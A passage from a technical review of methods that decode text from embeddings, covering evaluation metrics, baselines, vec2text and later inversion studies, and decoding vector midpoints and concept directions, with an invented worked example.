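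These intervals account only for the choice of test questions. Li and colleagues trained each decoder once and note that another training run could give a score outside the interval. Jayalath and Parker Jones trained theirs five times. With the correct brain recordings, the standard deviation across runs was 1.7 percentage points, far smaller than the improvement over the language model. In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, one measure varied by 2.3 points across three training runs of the same control, but the control's average differed from the real model's by only 0.2 points, so a single run could have suggested an effect in either direction.

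## How much of the text comes back

The controls test whether a decoder's predictions depend on the embedding, usually with the true preceding words supplied. To measure how much text the decoder can recover, researchers give it only the embedding and compare its output with the original. Results range from perfect copies to sentences that share only the original's topic. Much of the difference comes from text length and whether the method can query the encoder while decoding.

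### Measures of reconstructed text

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of outputs identical to their originals. A missing comma counts as a complete failure, so a decoder that recovers nearly every word can still score 0.

Word-overlap measures give partial credit. Token F1 is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the two texts, and it ignores their order. BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words, so it penalises jumbled word order. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.

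None of these metrics gives extra weight to the words that matter most. Suppose the original is "The council did not approve the new bridge in March". If each word counts as one token, "The council did approve the new bridge in March" has an F1 of 0.95, although it means the opposite. "In March, councillors rejected plans for a new bridge" keeps the meaning but scores only 0.42.

BERTScore, which compares words by the vectors a language model assigns them, gives paraphrases more credit but is high for almost any reasonable attempt. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, reconstructed texts from the embeddings of two commercial models and an open one. BERTScore was above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose, even where only 8 percent of the outputs matched the original exactly. They note that BERTScore doesn't measure the recovery of names or numbers.

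Those details need their own scores. A researcher can count how many of the names and numbers in the original come back, and how many of the names and numbers in the output are wrong. The second count matters more for interpretation, because a reader can't tell an invented surname from a recovered one. Negations are harder to count automatically, so a person or a language model has to judge whether the original supports each statement in the output, contradicts it or does neither.

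Different measures of recovery can give very different scores. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) tested its method, vec2text, on short clinical notes with fictitious names. The method reproduced only 26 percent of the notes exactly but recovered 89 percent of the full names. One error changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson", which barely affects word overlap but names a different person.

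When a language model judges the reconstructions, its judgments need a control too. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, asked GPT-4 whether reconstructed emails leaked any information about the originals. For one encoder, it answered yes for 92 percent of them, although the token F1 was only 22 out of 100. A generic business email might sometimes meet such a low standard by chance. Asking GPT-4 the same question about reconstructions paired with the wrong emails would show how often this happens.

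### Why re-embedding similarity needs a floor

The re-embedding check embeds the decoded text and computes the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the original one. It doesn't require the original text, and a paraphrase scores well if the encoder places it close to the original. But a similarity of 0.8 can be good or nearly worthless, depending on the encoder.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 with one encoder and 0.19 with another. With the encoder gte-base, 84.5 percent of pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8, though people rated only 24.5 percent that high. This happens because many encoders place all their embeddings in a narrow region, so even unrelated texts score well above zero. *Correlation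 Is Not Enough* (2026) puts the range for unrelated content at 0.4 to 0.7 in sentence vectors from the BERT family. Unrelated texts from a single domain, such as medical abstracts, will tend to score even higher.

Bad output can therefore score fairly high on embedding similarity. For a comparison in *Zero2Text* (2026), Kim, Kang and colleagues trained vec2text on only 1,000 texts and got near-gibberish such as "section has transition history system has unique". On web passages, the output's average similarity to the original embeddings was 0.50 with the encoder Qwen3-Embedding and 0.12 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. A decoder that scored 0.5 would be recovering some information from text-embedding-3-small but possibly none from Qwen3-Embedding.

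To find the floor, a researcher can compare each decoded text with the embeddings of other test texts from the same domain. If *f* is the average of these similarities and *s* is the average similarity to the right embedding, then

(s − f) / (1 − f)

is the share of the available range that the decoder covers. A similarity of 0.85 gives 0.40 if the floor is 0.75, but 0.83 if the floor is 0.10. Ranking avoids the problem of scale altogether: for each decoded text, the researcher checks whether its own source embedding is closer than those of, say, 999 other texts. Tacheny's results support this approach, since the six encoders ordered the sentence pairs about equally well even though their values differed.

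When a method chooses words to raise the similarity, the similarity is no longer independent evidence, and comparing it with a floor doesn't help. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a search of this kind on slightly noisy embeddings from gte-base. The search's outputs had a similarity of 0.96 but a token F1 of only 0.12. Vec2text, given clean embeddings from the same encoder, had a lower similarity of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.76. A one-pass decoder doesn't use the encoder while generating text, so its similarity is independent evidence unless the researcher generates many candidates and keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the original.

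### Comparison with a nearest-neighbour lookup

A decoder can also score well because its corpus is repetitive. A simple lookup, which needs no language model, shows how high a score this repetition allows. For each test embedding, it finds the most similar embedding in the decoder's training corpus and returns the corresponding text, which is scored with the same measures as the decoder's output. If the decoder isn't clearly better than the lookup, it may have learned only which training texts an embedding resembles.

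Suppose the test text is "What are the symptoms of asthma?" and the lookup returns "What are the symptoms of anaemia?" The lookup's F1 is 0.83, although it missed the only word that distinguishes the two questions. It will also do well on re-embedding similarity, because it picks the closest text available, so it is harder to beat than a floor based on random texts. A good decoder should beat the lookup most clearly on names and numbers.

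Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran no such lookup, no test with shuffled embeddings and no decoder without embeddings. Their highest score, 47.4 percent exact matches, was for instructions about health, and they suggest that repeated phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of..." may have contributed. A decoder can hardly reproduce hundreds of different sentences exactly without reading their embeddings, but without the missing baselines we can't tell how much the formulaic wording helped.

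### How vec2text works

Vec2text writes a text, checks it against the embedding and revises it:

1. **First guess.** A mapping with one hidden layer turns the embedding into 16 vectors, and T5-base, a small language model, writes a text from them. Morris and colleagues trained the language model as well as the mapping, on 5 million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens.
2. **Re-embedding.** The encoder computes the embedding of the guess.
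3. **Correction.** A second model receives the original embedding, the embedding of the guess and the difference between the two, along with the words of the guess. It writes a new text.
4. **Repetition.** The program repeats the second and third steps on the new text, up to 50 times.

The most thorough version keeps several candidate texts in each round, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the original embedding. The correction model was trained to produce the true text after seeing a first guess, so it could learn which changes in wording go with which differences between embeddings.

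In one example, the original text is about the German painter and glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but only "artist" as the profession, with a birth date of 11 August 1974 and Erlangen as the birthplace. Its similarity to the original embedding was 0.85. The second guess had the right profession and year but the wrong day and town. The third was correct except for a missing comma, and the fourth was exact. The second and third guesses both had a similarity of 0.99, so the re-embedding check did not distinguish the guess with the wrong day and town from the one missing only a comma.

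These are the 2023 results for 32-token Wikipedia passages and the encoder GTR-base:

| Method | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 31.9 | 67 | 0.0% | 0.91 |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 80 | 0.0% | 0.96 |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 96 | 40.2% | 0.99 |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 97 | 40.6% | 0.99 |
| 50 corrections, several candidates | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% | 0.99 |

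Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the last test with the published models and got 94 percent.

### What the gap means for one-pass decoders

The first guess never reproduced a passage exactly, but the same embeddings contained enough information to recover 92 percent of the passages. A wrong date from a one-pass decoder is therefore not evidence that the encoder discarded the date.

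Morris and colleagues trained every weight of the model that wrote the first guess, and it still made such errors, so freezing the language model isn't their main cause. A frozen language model with a small mapping is unlikely to do better, so it probably won't reproduce the text exactly. Recovering two thirds of the tokens is still enough to convey the subject. Rep2Text similarly kept the topic of a list of films but changed the numbers.

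In a separate test, vec2text reproduced 52 percent of the passages after 50 rounds, but only 4.2 percent when it revised its text without re-embedding it. The quality of the first guess had little effect. After 20 rounds, the method reproduced 50.0 percent of the passages when it started from random tokens and 51.6 percent when it started from its own first guess. Generating several first guesses and keeping the one with the closest embedding reached at most 1 percent.

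The language model could write the exact text if it received a suitable vector, as *Memory Tokens* showed, but the mapping has to find that vector in a single calculation, without checking the result. In terms of usable information, a reader that can query the encoder belongs to a larger family than one that can't, and it extracts much more information from the same embedding.

Recovering the exact wording also seems to depend on very small differences between embeddings. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to the embeddings, BLEU fell to 13 percent of its original value, while search quality dropped by only 2 percent. Seputis and Langerak stored each coordinate with 8 bits instead of full precision. On one collection of arguments, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 and search quality didn't change. Both tests used decoders trained on unmodified embeddings, so part of the loss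 may come from the unfamiliar input. Keeping embeddings at full precision is still safer for decoding, because compression that doesn't harm search can remove detail the decoder needs.

### Recovery in 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended recovery to newer encoders and reduced the training it requires, but the encoder still has to help at some stage. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published reconstruction methods and finds that all of them need either access to the encoder or a set of texts matched with their embeddings. The main results are:

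| Source | Texts | Decoder trained for the encoder? | Encoder queried while decoding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 32 tokens, Wikipedia | Yes | Yes, 50 rounds | 92.0% exact |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 tokens, web passages | No | Yes | Token F1 of 50 to 60 |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 32 tokens, web and biomedical | No | Yes | ROUGE-1 of 22 to 38 |
| Elaasar and Lopes | 60 to 80 characters, five kinds | Yes | Yes, up to 5 rounds | 6.0% to 47.4% exact |

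**Commercial embedding models.** Elaasar and Lopes, whose study appeared in November 2026, trained vec2text for three encoders on a corpus of about 8.8 million web passages. They tested it on 800 short texts of each kind, and these are the percentages of exact matches, ignoring capitals:

| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
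| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The paraphrases reworded the general instructions but kept their intended meaning, and fewer of them came back exactly. This may be because the decoder recovers the meaning and then produces the most usual wording for it, which matches an ordinary instruction more often than a reworded one. Elaasar and Lopes caution that the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. They trained each model once and report no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences between encoders may not be real. The ranking of encoders also depends on the measure. For paraphrases, Mistral's model beat GTR-base on exact match but had a lower BLEU score, 13.8 against 24.4.

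Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, removed the encoder from the decoding stage. The decoder starts with 32 blank positions, predicts all their tokens together and fills them in over several passes. The embedding changes how every layer of the decoder scales and shifts its internal values. Xiao trained a separate decoder for each encoder on 2 million multilingual web texts.

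The decoders predicted 76.0 to 81.3 percent of tokens correctly, but Xiao states that these figures come from the training data and do not measure performance on new texts. Xiao's own web page gives the 81.3 percent without this warning. The highest rate of exact matches was 13.1 percent. An unconditional language model got 2.1 percent of tokens right, so the embedding helped. In a small test on one sentence translated into ten languages, the best average re-embedding similarity ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 across encoders. Xiao says the decoders fall short of vec2text mainly because they never check whether their output maps back to the original embedding. A one-pass decoder with a frozen language model has the same limitation.

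Zhang and colleagues' ZSinvert doesn't need a separate decoder for each encoder. It uses an ordinary language model to propose the next words and keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the original text's embedding. A second model, trained once on 400 texts and their reconstructions, then rewrites the results into a more likely original. For GTR, this rewriting raised the token F1 from 32 to 54 but lowered the re-embedding similarity from 0.94 to 0.87, so the two measures disagree here too.

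The outputs often keep the content but change its order. ZSinvert recovered both numbers and the subject from a passage about paying around $450 to remove a 45-foot tree. Its scores may not be reliable, though. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of about 50 on gte-base embeddings with a small amount of noise. When Wang and colleagues ran ZSinvert with the same amount of noise on a different mixture of texts, they got 12, and nobody has explained the difference.

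Zero2Text needs no training beforehand. It also builds a text word by word, but it estimates most similarities with its own encoder and learns during decoding how to translate between that encoder's embeddings and the target encoder's. It still sent an average of 2,180 texts to the OpenAI encoder for each reconstruction. Given a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, it recovered the protocol's name and purpose but added that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry, which the original did not mention.

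For GTR-base, the 2023 study reports 92 percent exact matches on Wikipedia, while the 2026 study by Elaasar and Lopes reports 9 percent. These results cannot be compared because the setups differ. Elaasar and Lopes trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens instead of 32-token Wikipedia passages, and they allowed 5 rounds of correction with one candidate instead of 50 rounds with several.

The vec2text scores in the Zero2Text study don't show how much text vec2text can recover, because Kim and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 texts to match the conditions of another method. The original was trained on 5 million. Their comparison shows that vec2text fails with little data, but not that Zero2Text recovers more than a fully trained vec2text. Xiao's accuracy was measured on training data, so it can't be compared with test results from other studies. A token F1 of 50 can't be ranked against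 a ROUGE-1 of 38 either, because they are different metrics computed on different texts.

### Longer texts and unfamiliar subjects

An embedding has a fixed size, so a longer text leaves fewer coordinates for each word. Morris and colleagues measured the effect with a decoder for OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002, trained on web passages from MS MARCO. Seputis and Langerak repeated the tests. The table gives BLEU scores.

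| Collection | Average tokens | First guess only, 2023 | vec2text, 2023 | vec2text, 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 15.7 | 36.2 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal-1M | 23.7 | 13.2 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO | 72.1 | 15.5 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-FEVER | 73.4 | 12.8 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions | 94.7 | 11.0 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| TREC-News | 128.0 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

In both studies, recovery falls steeply as texts get longer. Seputis and Langerak got lower scores on several collections, perhaps because the original tests used other versions of the model and as few as 90 texts. The effect of subject matter is harder to isolate because the collections also differ in text length. MS MARCO and Climate-FEVER texts are almost the same length, but only MS MARCO resembles the training data. Their scores differed by 15 points in the original study and by 3 in the repeat.

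Token F1 can hide the effect of length. When Zhang and colleagues tested texts of 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens, F1 stayed between 48 and 53, while the re-embedding similarity fell from 0.81 to 0.73. This is probably because two long texts share many common words whatever they are about. Even the first guesses for the TREC-News texts, with a BLEU score of 4.9, had an F1 of 35.

A decoder trained on long texts can do poorly on short ones. When Seputis and Langerak tested the decoder in the table, which was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, it reproduced 4.8 percent of 32-token passages. Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9 percent for a version trained on 32-token passages. So the validation texts should match the target texts in length as well as in subject.

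Some of the difficulty with unfamiliar subjects comes from the decoder, not the encoder. Zero2Text has no trained decoder to be biased towards one subject, and with text-embedding-3-small it scored almost as well on biomedical texts as on web passages (a ROUGE-1 of 36.4 against 37.9). Specialised vocabulary isn't always an obstacle for trained decoders. Wang and colleagues' version of vec2text had an F1 of 0.85 on medical exam questions, compared with 0.87 on texts like its training data. Its F1 was 0.43 on news texts, which were about twice as long as the questions.

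Embeddings retain some spelling as well as meaning, so a decoder can recover even strings with little meaning. Seputis and Langerak's decoder for the OpenAI model recovered 36 percent of simple passwords, such as "mafia4", and 4 percent of long, complex ones.

Linus Lee's published reconstructions from OpenAI embeddings show how decoding can fail. Lee trained a mapping and a decoder on English Wikipedia, so other kinds of text were unfamiliar. "My name is Linus Lee" came back as "I My name is Lee Lin". The title of a research paper, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", produced several confused sentences about scale and grammar. The decoder rendered "OpenAI today announced GPT-4", the start of a longer sentence, as "Google LP has announced GAT4M" and garbled the names of the tests that followed. Each reconstruction kept the general subject but lost the names. However, a two-sentence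 description of Lee's research came back word for word, which is so unlike the other results that it would be worth checking whether the description was in the decoder's training data.

Lee also generated five outputs from the embedding of one short story, in which scientists in the Andes find unicorns that speak perfect English. All five mention the Andes and a group of researchers, but the language spoken varies, and one output has a "white squirrel" instead of a unicorn. Sampling several outputs helps to identify unstable details. Four of the five place the discovery in Peru, which the original never mentions, so agreement between outputs doesn't prove that a detail came from the embedding.

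## Decoding vectors that no text produced

Decoding a text's embedding reveals little new to a reader who already has the text. Decoding is more useful for vectors that no text produced, such as the average embedding of a thousand customer complaints, the midpoint between the embeddings of two research abstracts, or the embedding of a report after a shift towards "more optimistic". The decoded text could show what the texts in a cluster have in common or what a direction in the embedding space means. But a decoder is hardest to test on these vectors, because there is no original text to compare its output with.

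### Averages, midpoints and directions

For a cluster of *n* embeddings, the vector to decode is the average, rescaled to length 1 if the encoder's embeddings have that length:

m = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

c = m / ‖m‖

Here ‖m‖, the length of m, shows how similar the texts are. In a large cluster of length-1 embeddings whose pairs have an average cosine of 0.64, ‖m‖ is about 0.8. Averaging keeps what the texts share and cancels much of the rest. But a decoder trained on single texts has learned to write names, dates and places, so it will probably invent some for the average too. If half the cluster is football reports and half is recipes, the average may describe neither.

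A point between two texts A and B is

e(λ) = λ·e_A + (1 − λ)·e_B

where λ = 0.5 gives the midpoint. Values below 0 or above 1 continue the line beyond one of the texts. Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Innovators*, list both options as ways to generate new ideas but tested only points near the middle, with λ between 0.45 and 0.55. They also discarded most of the decoded ideas, keeping those that GPT-4o rated as relevant and highly original, so the surviving ideas don't show what a typical midpoint decodes to.

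Moving an embedding along a concept direction requires two groups of texts that differ in the concept. A linear classifier learns to separate their embeddings with the score

f(e) = w · e + b

The score is positive on one side of a flat boundary and negative on the other. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, so moving along it raises the score fastest. The direction is v = w/‖w‖, and the shifted embedding is

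e′ = (e + αv) / ‖e + αv‖

where α sets the distance, and a negative α moves the embedding the opposite way. Interpretability researchers call v a concept activation vector.

A simpler method subtracts one group's average embedding from the other's. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers an image generator, takes differences between the text-encoder vectors of paired prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Subtracting averages can give a different direction from training a classifier. A classifier may put weight on coordinates that only help it cancel noise, while a difference of averages includes everything else that differs between the groups. Using pairs that differ only in the concept reduces both problems.

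The idea of decoding the results of vector arithmetic is older than these systems. In 2020, Kerscher and Eger suggested decoding sentence analogies, modeled on the well-known word-vector sums with "king", "man" and "woman".

### The Embedding Language Model

In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) developed this use of decoding with a system called the Embedding Language Model. They computed film embeddings from plot descriptions and reviews, and trained a mapping with one hidden layer to place these embeddings inside the prompts of a language model, PaLM 2-XS. The 24 training tasks included summarising a film, reviewing it and making it funnier. A larger model wrote the target answers from the film's title, which the Embedding Language Model never received.

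Training began with 20,000 steps for the mapping alone, followed by 300,000 for the whole model, including the language model. Tennenholtz and colleagues found the first stage essential. In a toy test, the model had to output "one" for the vector (1, 0) and "two" for (0, 1). Without a separate first stage, it still gave the same word for both after more than 100,000 steps. With the first stage, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

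The paper's main automatic measure, semantic consistency, is the same as the re-embedding check. On test films, task averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.96. A high score didn't always mean a correct answer. Lists of similarities and differences between two films scored 0.86, but human raters gave them only 0.37 out of 1 for consistency with the plots.

Averaging the embedding of *Forrest Gump* with that of another film gives a vector that no text produced. The texts decoded from these midpoints were more consistent with them than descriptions by PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, which described the blend without receiving the vector. Consistency tended to fall as the point moved away from both films, and as an embedding moved further along a concept direction.

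One decoded midpoint, between *Forrest Gump* and *I, Robot*, is about a kind, naive man in South Carolina who befriends a damaged robot. The blend is recognisable, but the man shares his name, Charlie Baileygates, with the hero of an unrelated comedy, *Me, Myself & Irene*, and the robot comes from a crashed spaceship.

Tennenholtz and colleagues also decoded user vectors derived only from film ratings. These vectors had no source text to compare with a decoded profile, so they tested whether the profile could predict the user's ranking of films. The predictions improved as they moved the vectors further along concept directions. They suggest that extreme tastes are easier to predict, so the improvement doesn't show that the decoding became more accurate.

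One example moves the vector of a user who disliked comedies towards "funny", and the decoded profile then includes a liking for funny films. But the example compares this profile with the user's reference profile, not with the profile decoded from the unmoved vector. The two profiles also differ in other entries, such as a liking for dark films in the reference and a dislike of films that are too dark in the decoded profile. Some of these differences may be ordinary decoding errors that were there before the vector moved.

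### ctELM

In January 2026, Ondov and colleagues applied the method to clinical trials and published their code. Their system, ctELM, decodes embeddings that the encoder bge-large-en-v1.5 produces from trial abstracts. A two-layer mapping with about 10.5 million parameters turns the embedding's 1,024 numbers into 2,048, then into one prefix vector of 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B.

The training set contained 190,654 abstracts and covered five tasks: writing the abstract, one of its sections or a plain-language summary, and listing five similarities or five differences between two trials. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target summaries, similarities and differences.

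Ondov and colleagues compared two training schedules. One-phase training trains the mapping and low-rank changes to Llama's attention layers together. Two-phase training first trains the mapping alone, with Llama frozen, and then trains both. Both schedules change Llama, so a text-only baseline would need its own fine-tuning.

These are the average re-embedding similarities for whole abstracts, with a setting that discourages repetition in ctELM's output:

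| Decoder | Similarity |
|---|---|
| vec2text, as published | 0.70 |
| vec2text, trained further on whole abstracts | 0.77 |
| vec2text, one embedding per section | 0.82 |
| ctELM, one phase, 190,000 examples, three tasks | 0.83 |
| ctELM, two phases, 190,000 examples, three tasks | 0.86 |
| ctELM, one phase, 1.2 million examples, five tasks | 0.86 |
| ctELM, two phases, 1.2 million examples, five tasks | 0.87 |

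With more data, the extra phase raised the score by only 0.01 and doubled the training time from 13 to 26 hours, so Ondov and colleagues used the one-phase model, which scored 0.86, for their later tests. The best baseline had the advantage of receiving a separate embedding for each section, but it was also at a disadvantage because Morris and colleagues built vec2text on a much smaller language model.

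A second evaluation suggests that ctELM improved the writing much more than the content. A language model judge scored the fluency of ctELM's output at 0.92, against 0.29 for the best vec2text version. It scored consistency with the original trial at only 0.34, against 0.26. ctELM replaced one anti-nausea drug with another of the same class and changed 463 patients to 1,000. In another case, it changed "daily interruption of sedation" to "daily sedation", which is nearly the opposite treatment.

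#### Midpoints between trials

The similarity fell slightly, from 0.86 to 0.82, when the same model decoded midpoints between random pairs of trials. One midpoint was between a trial of group therapy for depressed adolescents and a study of patients who dropped out of a hypertension trial. Its decoded text described cognitive behavioural therapy to improve medication adherence and depression in people with high blood pressure. Another midpoint, between a study of indigestion and one of opioids and bladder function, produced a comparison of two injected drugs for constipation, although neither study was about constipation.

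Two medically trained authors then tried to tell decoded midpoints from real abstracts. They mistook the decoded one for the real one in 22 of 50 pairs, where guessing would give about 25. For vec2text, which decoded ordinary embeddings, they made this mistake in 1 of 50 pairs. This tests whether the text is plausible, and a decoder that ignored the vector and wrote a typical trial abstract could pass just as well.

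#### Directions for sex and age

To find a direction for sex, Ondov and colleagues collected 25 trials with only male participants and 25 with only female ones, leaving out conditions and procedures specific to one sex. GPT-4o rewrote each abstract with the sex reversed, which gave 100 abstracts in matched pairs. They got the direction from a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. They found the direction for age the same way, using trials on children and trials on people aged 65 or over.

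They moved embeddings by different values of α, rescaled them to length 1 and decoded them. GPT-4o then extracted the participants' sex or age from each output. The participants' sex or age changed completely at an α of around 1 or −1. Smaller moves along the sex direction produced a mixture of male, female and neutral trials. Smaller moves along the age direction produced some trials with participants between childhood and old age, and others at both extremes. The re-embedding similarity stayed fairly high but dropped somewhat when the change was complete.

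This is good evidence that the decoded participants depend on the direction, but weaker evidence that nothing else in the trial changed, because the extraction covered only sex and age.

### Why success on ordinary embeddings is not enough

Perplexity measures how well the decoder predicts the tokens of a target text, and the midpoint of two embeddings has no such text. Either parent's text would be the wrong target, since a good decoder should give each one a lower probability from the midpoint than from its own embedding. The matched and shuffled losses also need a target, so they are undefined here.

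The loss on ordinary texts doesn't measure how well the decoder handles vectors that no text produced. The mapping was trained only on embeddings of real texts, so nothing in the training constrains its output for other vectors, but the language model will still write something fluent. Kuratov and colleagues searched for vectors that reproduce a given text, and found that the midpoint between two such vectors can fail to reproduce it.

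In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) compress a text into 256 vectors, rather than a single embedding, and reproduce up to 97 percent of documents exactly. Yet they report that the midpoint between two texts is "usually not a meaningful semantic average". The decoded text often keeps the sentence structure of one or both texts and swaps the people, actions or clauses.

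They also found that free generation, the only kind of generation available for these vectors, can get worse even when the loss falls. In one comparison, raising the rank of the low-rank changes cut the loss on held-out texts from 0.083 to 0.012, but the share of documents reproduced exactly fell from 30.6 to 0.4 percent.

Some vectors may have no suitable text. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, searched for coherent texts whose embeddings come close to chosen points on maps of video games and computer science papers. For gaps inside the mapped region, the best text had a median cosine of 0.57 with the target for games and 0.47 for papers, slightly better than the nearest existing item. For isolated random directions, the medians were 0.07 and 0.06. A decoder will still write a fluent description of such a direction, even though the search found no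 text near it.

Aguilar Martín also tested a language model that received a point's nearest neighbours and a score for each attempt. When the neighbours came from a different point, the model's texts moved towards those neighbours. A text written this way can therefore describe the neighbours rather than the point. The study doesn't cover decoders that receive the vector itself.

### Substitutes for the missing text

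The re-embedding check still works when no text produced the vector, because the decoded text's embedding can be compared with the vector. But the usual baseline, the similarity between unrelated texts, is too low. If two length-1 embeddings have cosine *c*, each has a cosine of √((1 + *c*)/2) with their rescaled midpoint. For *c* = 0.5, that is 0.87, so a decoder that copied one of the two parent texts word for word would score higher than ctELM did on midpoints. A convincing blend should be closer to the midpoint than either parent is, or at least be about equally similar to both parents. For a shifted embedding, the baseline is the text decoded before the shift.

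Any large enough move will change the decoder's output, so moving an embedding along a concept direction should change the concept much more often than moving it equally far along random directions. One way to make the moves equal is to remove each direction's component along the original embedding e and rescale the rest to length 1. A move of α along any of these directions then gives a cosine of 1/√(1 + α²) with e.

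Random directions mostly lead away from real texts, which makes them an easy control to beat. A harder control is to shuffle the labels of the two groups and refit the classifier. The resulting direction comes from real embeddings but has no consistent connection with the concept.

If a direction represents a concept, moving further along it should usually change the concept more. Individual outputs need checking as well as averages, because an average age of 40 could come from trials on 40-year-olds or from an even mix of trials on children and pensioners. A sudden jump from children to pensioners doesn't prove that the direction is wrong. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the stages of many concepts in image generators don't lie on a straight line, so a single direction misses the intermediate ones.

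**Agreement across repeated samples.** Details that change each time the decoder samples a text from the same vector are probably inventions. Pathak and colleagues checked for such changes using vectors that another model had generated from images, without any source text. Five captions decoded from one set of vectors differed on average by 1.6 percent of their words, while captions from different sets for the same image differed by 83 percent. Agreement shows that the vectors determine the output, but the output can still be wrong. The same system described a sign reading "Maverick Tennis" as "Convention Tennis Tennis".

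A related check adds a little noise to the vector before decoding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) does this to the difference between two sentence embeddings in a brief test with the decoder SONAR. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.001 per coordinate, or a length of about 0.03 over 1,024 coordinates.

**Unrelated content should not change.** Moving a trial's embedding from men to women should leave the drug, disease and design in the decoded text the same. A researcher can extract these details from the text decoded before and after the move and count the changes. Moving the embedding the same distance in random directions shows how many changes to expect from distance alone. Exact figures may be especially likely to change. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) reports that noise in sentence embeddings did more damage on maths problems, which depend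 on precise numbers.

The two main studies ran only some of these checks:

| Check | Embedding Language Model | ctELM |
|---|---|---|
| Re-embedding | Yes, for midpoints and film directions | Yes, for midpoints and directions |
| Random directions | Not reported | Not reported |
| Graded response | Consistency at several distances, but no count of how often the concept changed | Yes, for sex and age |
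| Repeated samples | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unrelated content | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |

*SMOTExT* (Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues, 2025) used none of the five controls, but its example shows why they matter. It used a frozen language model and a small mapping to decode a point between the descriptions of two patients, a healthy 24-year-old with a sore throat and a 78-year-old with diabetes and heart disease. The output described a 72-year-old with diabetes, a cough and chest pain, who had given up smoking ten years earlier and had a suspicious chest X-ray. A physician found the case realistic, but neither original description mentions the smoking history or the X-ray.

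They also trained a topic classifier on 2,600 decoded texts. It reached 80.4 percent accuracy, against 83.6 percent for one trained on 1,000 real texts. Topics evidently survive the process well, but this is a much weaker result than the details in the medical example would suggest.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has a decoder for local news reports and wants to know whether the encoder represents residents' attitudes to council plans. The figures in this example are invented.

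The researcher collects 150 reports in which residents oppose a plan and 150 in which they support one. A language model rewrites each report with the opposite attitude, so both groups cover the same libraries, car parks and bridges. A linear classifier trained on the 600 embeddings labels 93 percent of new reports correctly. Its weight vector, rescaled to length 1, is the direction v from opposition to support.

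The next step uses 50 other reports, all describing residents' opposition. One begins "Residents opposed the council's plan to move the library to Mill Street." Without a shift, the decoder returns "Residents objected to the council's plan to move the library to Mill Road." The wrong street is an ordinary decoding error, so later outputs should be compared with this sentence, not the original.

The researcher then moves the embedding by three distances along v and along a random direction, always choosing the most probable token:

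| α | Concept direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Residents raised concerns about the council's plan to move the library to Mill Road. | Residents objected to the council's plan to move the library to Mill Road. |
| 0.5 | Residents were divided over the council's plan to move the library to Mill Road. | Residents objected to the council's plan to move the library to Mill Lane. |
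| 1 | Residents welcomed the council's plan for a new sports hall. | Parents objected to the county's plan to close a village school. |

One report is weak evidence, so the researcher repeats this for all 50 reports, with 20 random directions and 20 directions computed from shuffled labels. A person who doesn't know which vector produced each output records whether residents are in favour and whether the plan still has the same subject.

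| α | In favour: concept | In favour: random | In favour: shuffled labels | Same subject: concept | Same subject: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 4% | 5% | 88% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 5% | 8% | 80% | 81% |
| 1 | 86% | 9% | 15% | 48% | 50% |

Support rises steadily along the concept direction but hardly at all along the others. The subject changes about equally often in both cases, so the sports hall at α = 1 is probably an effect of the distance and isn't evidence about attitudes.

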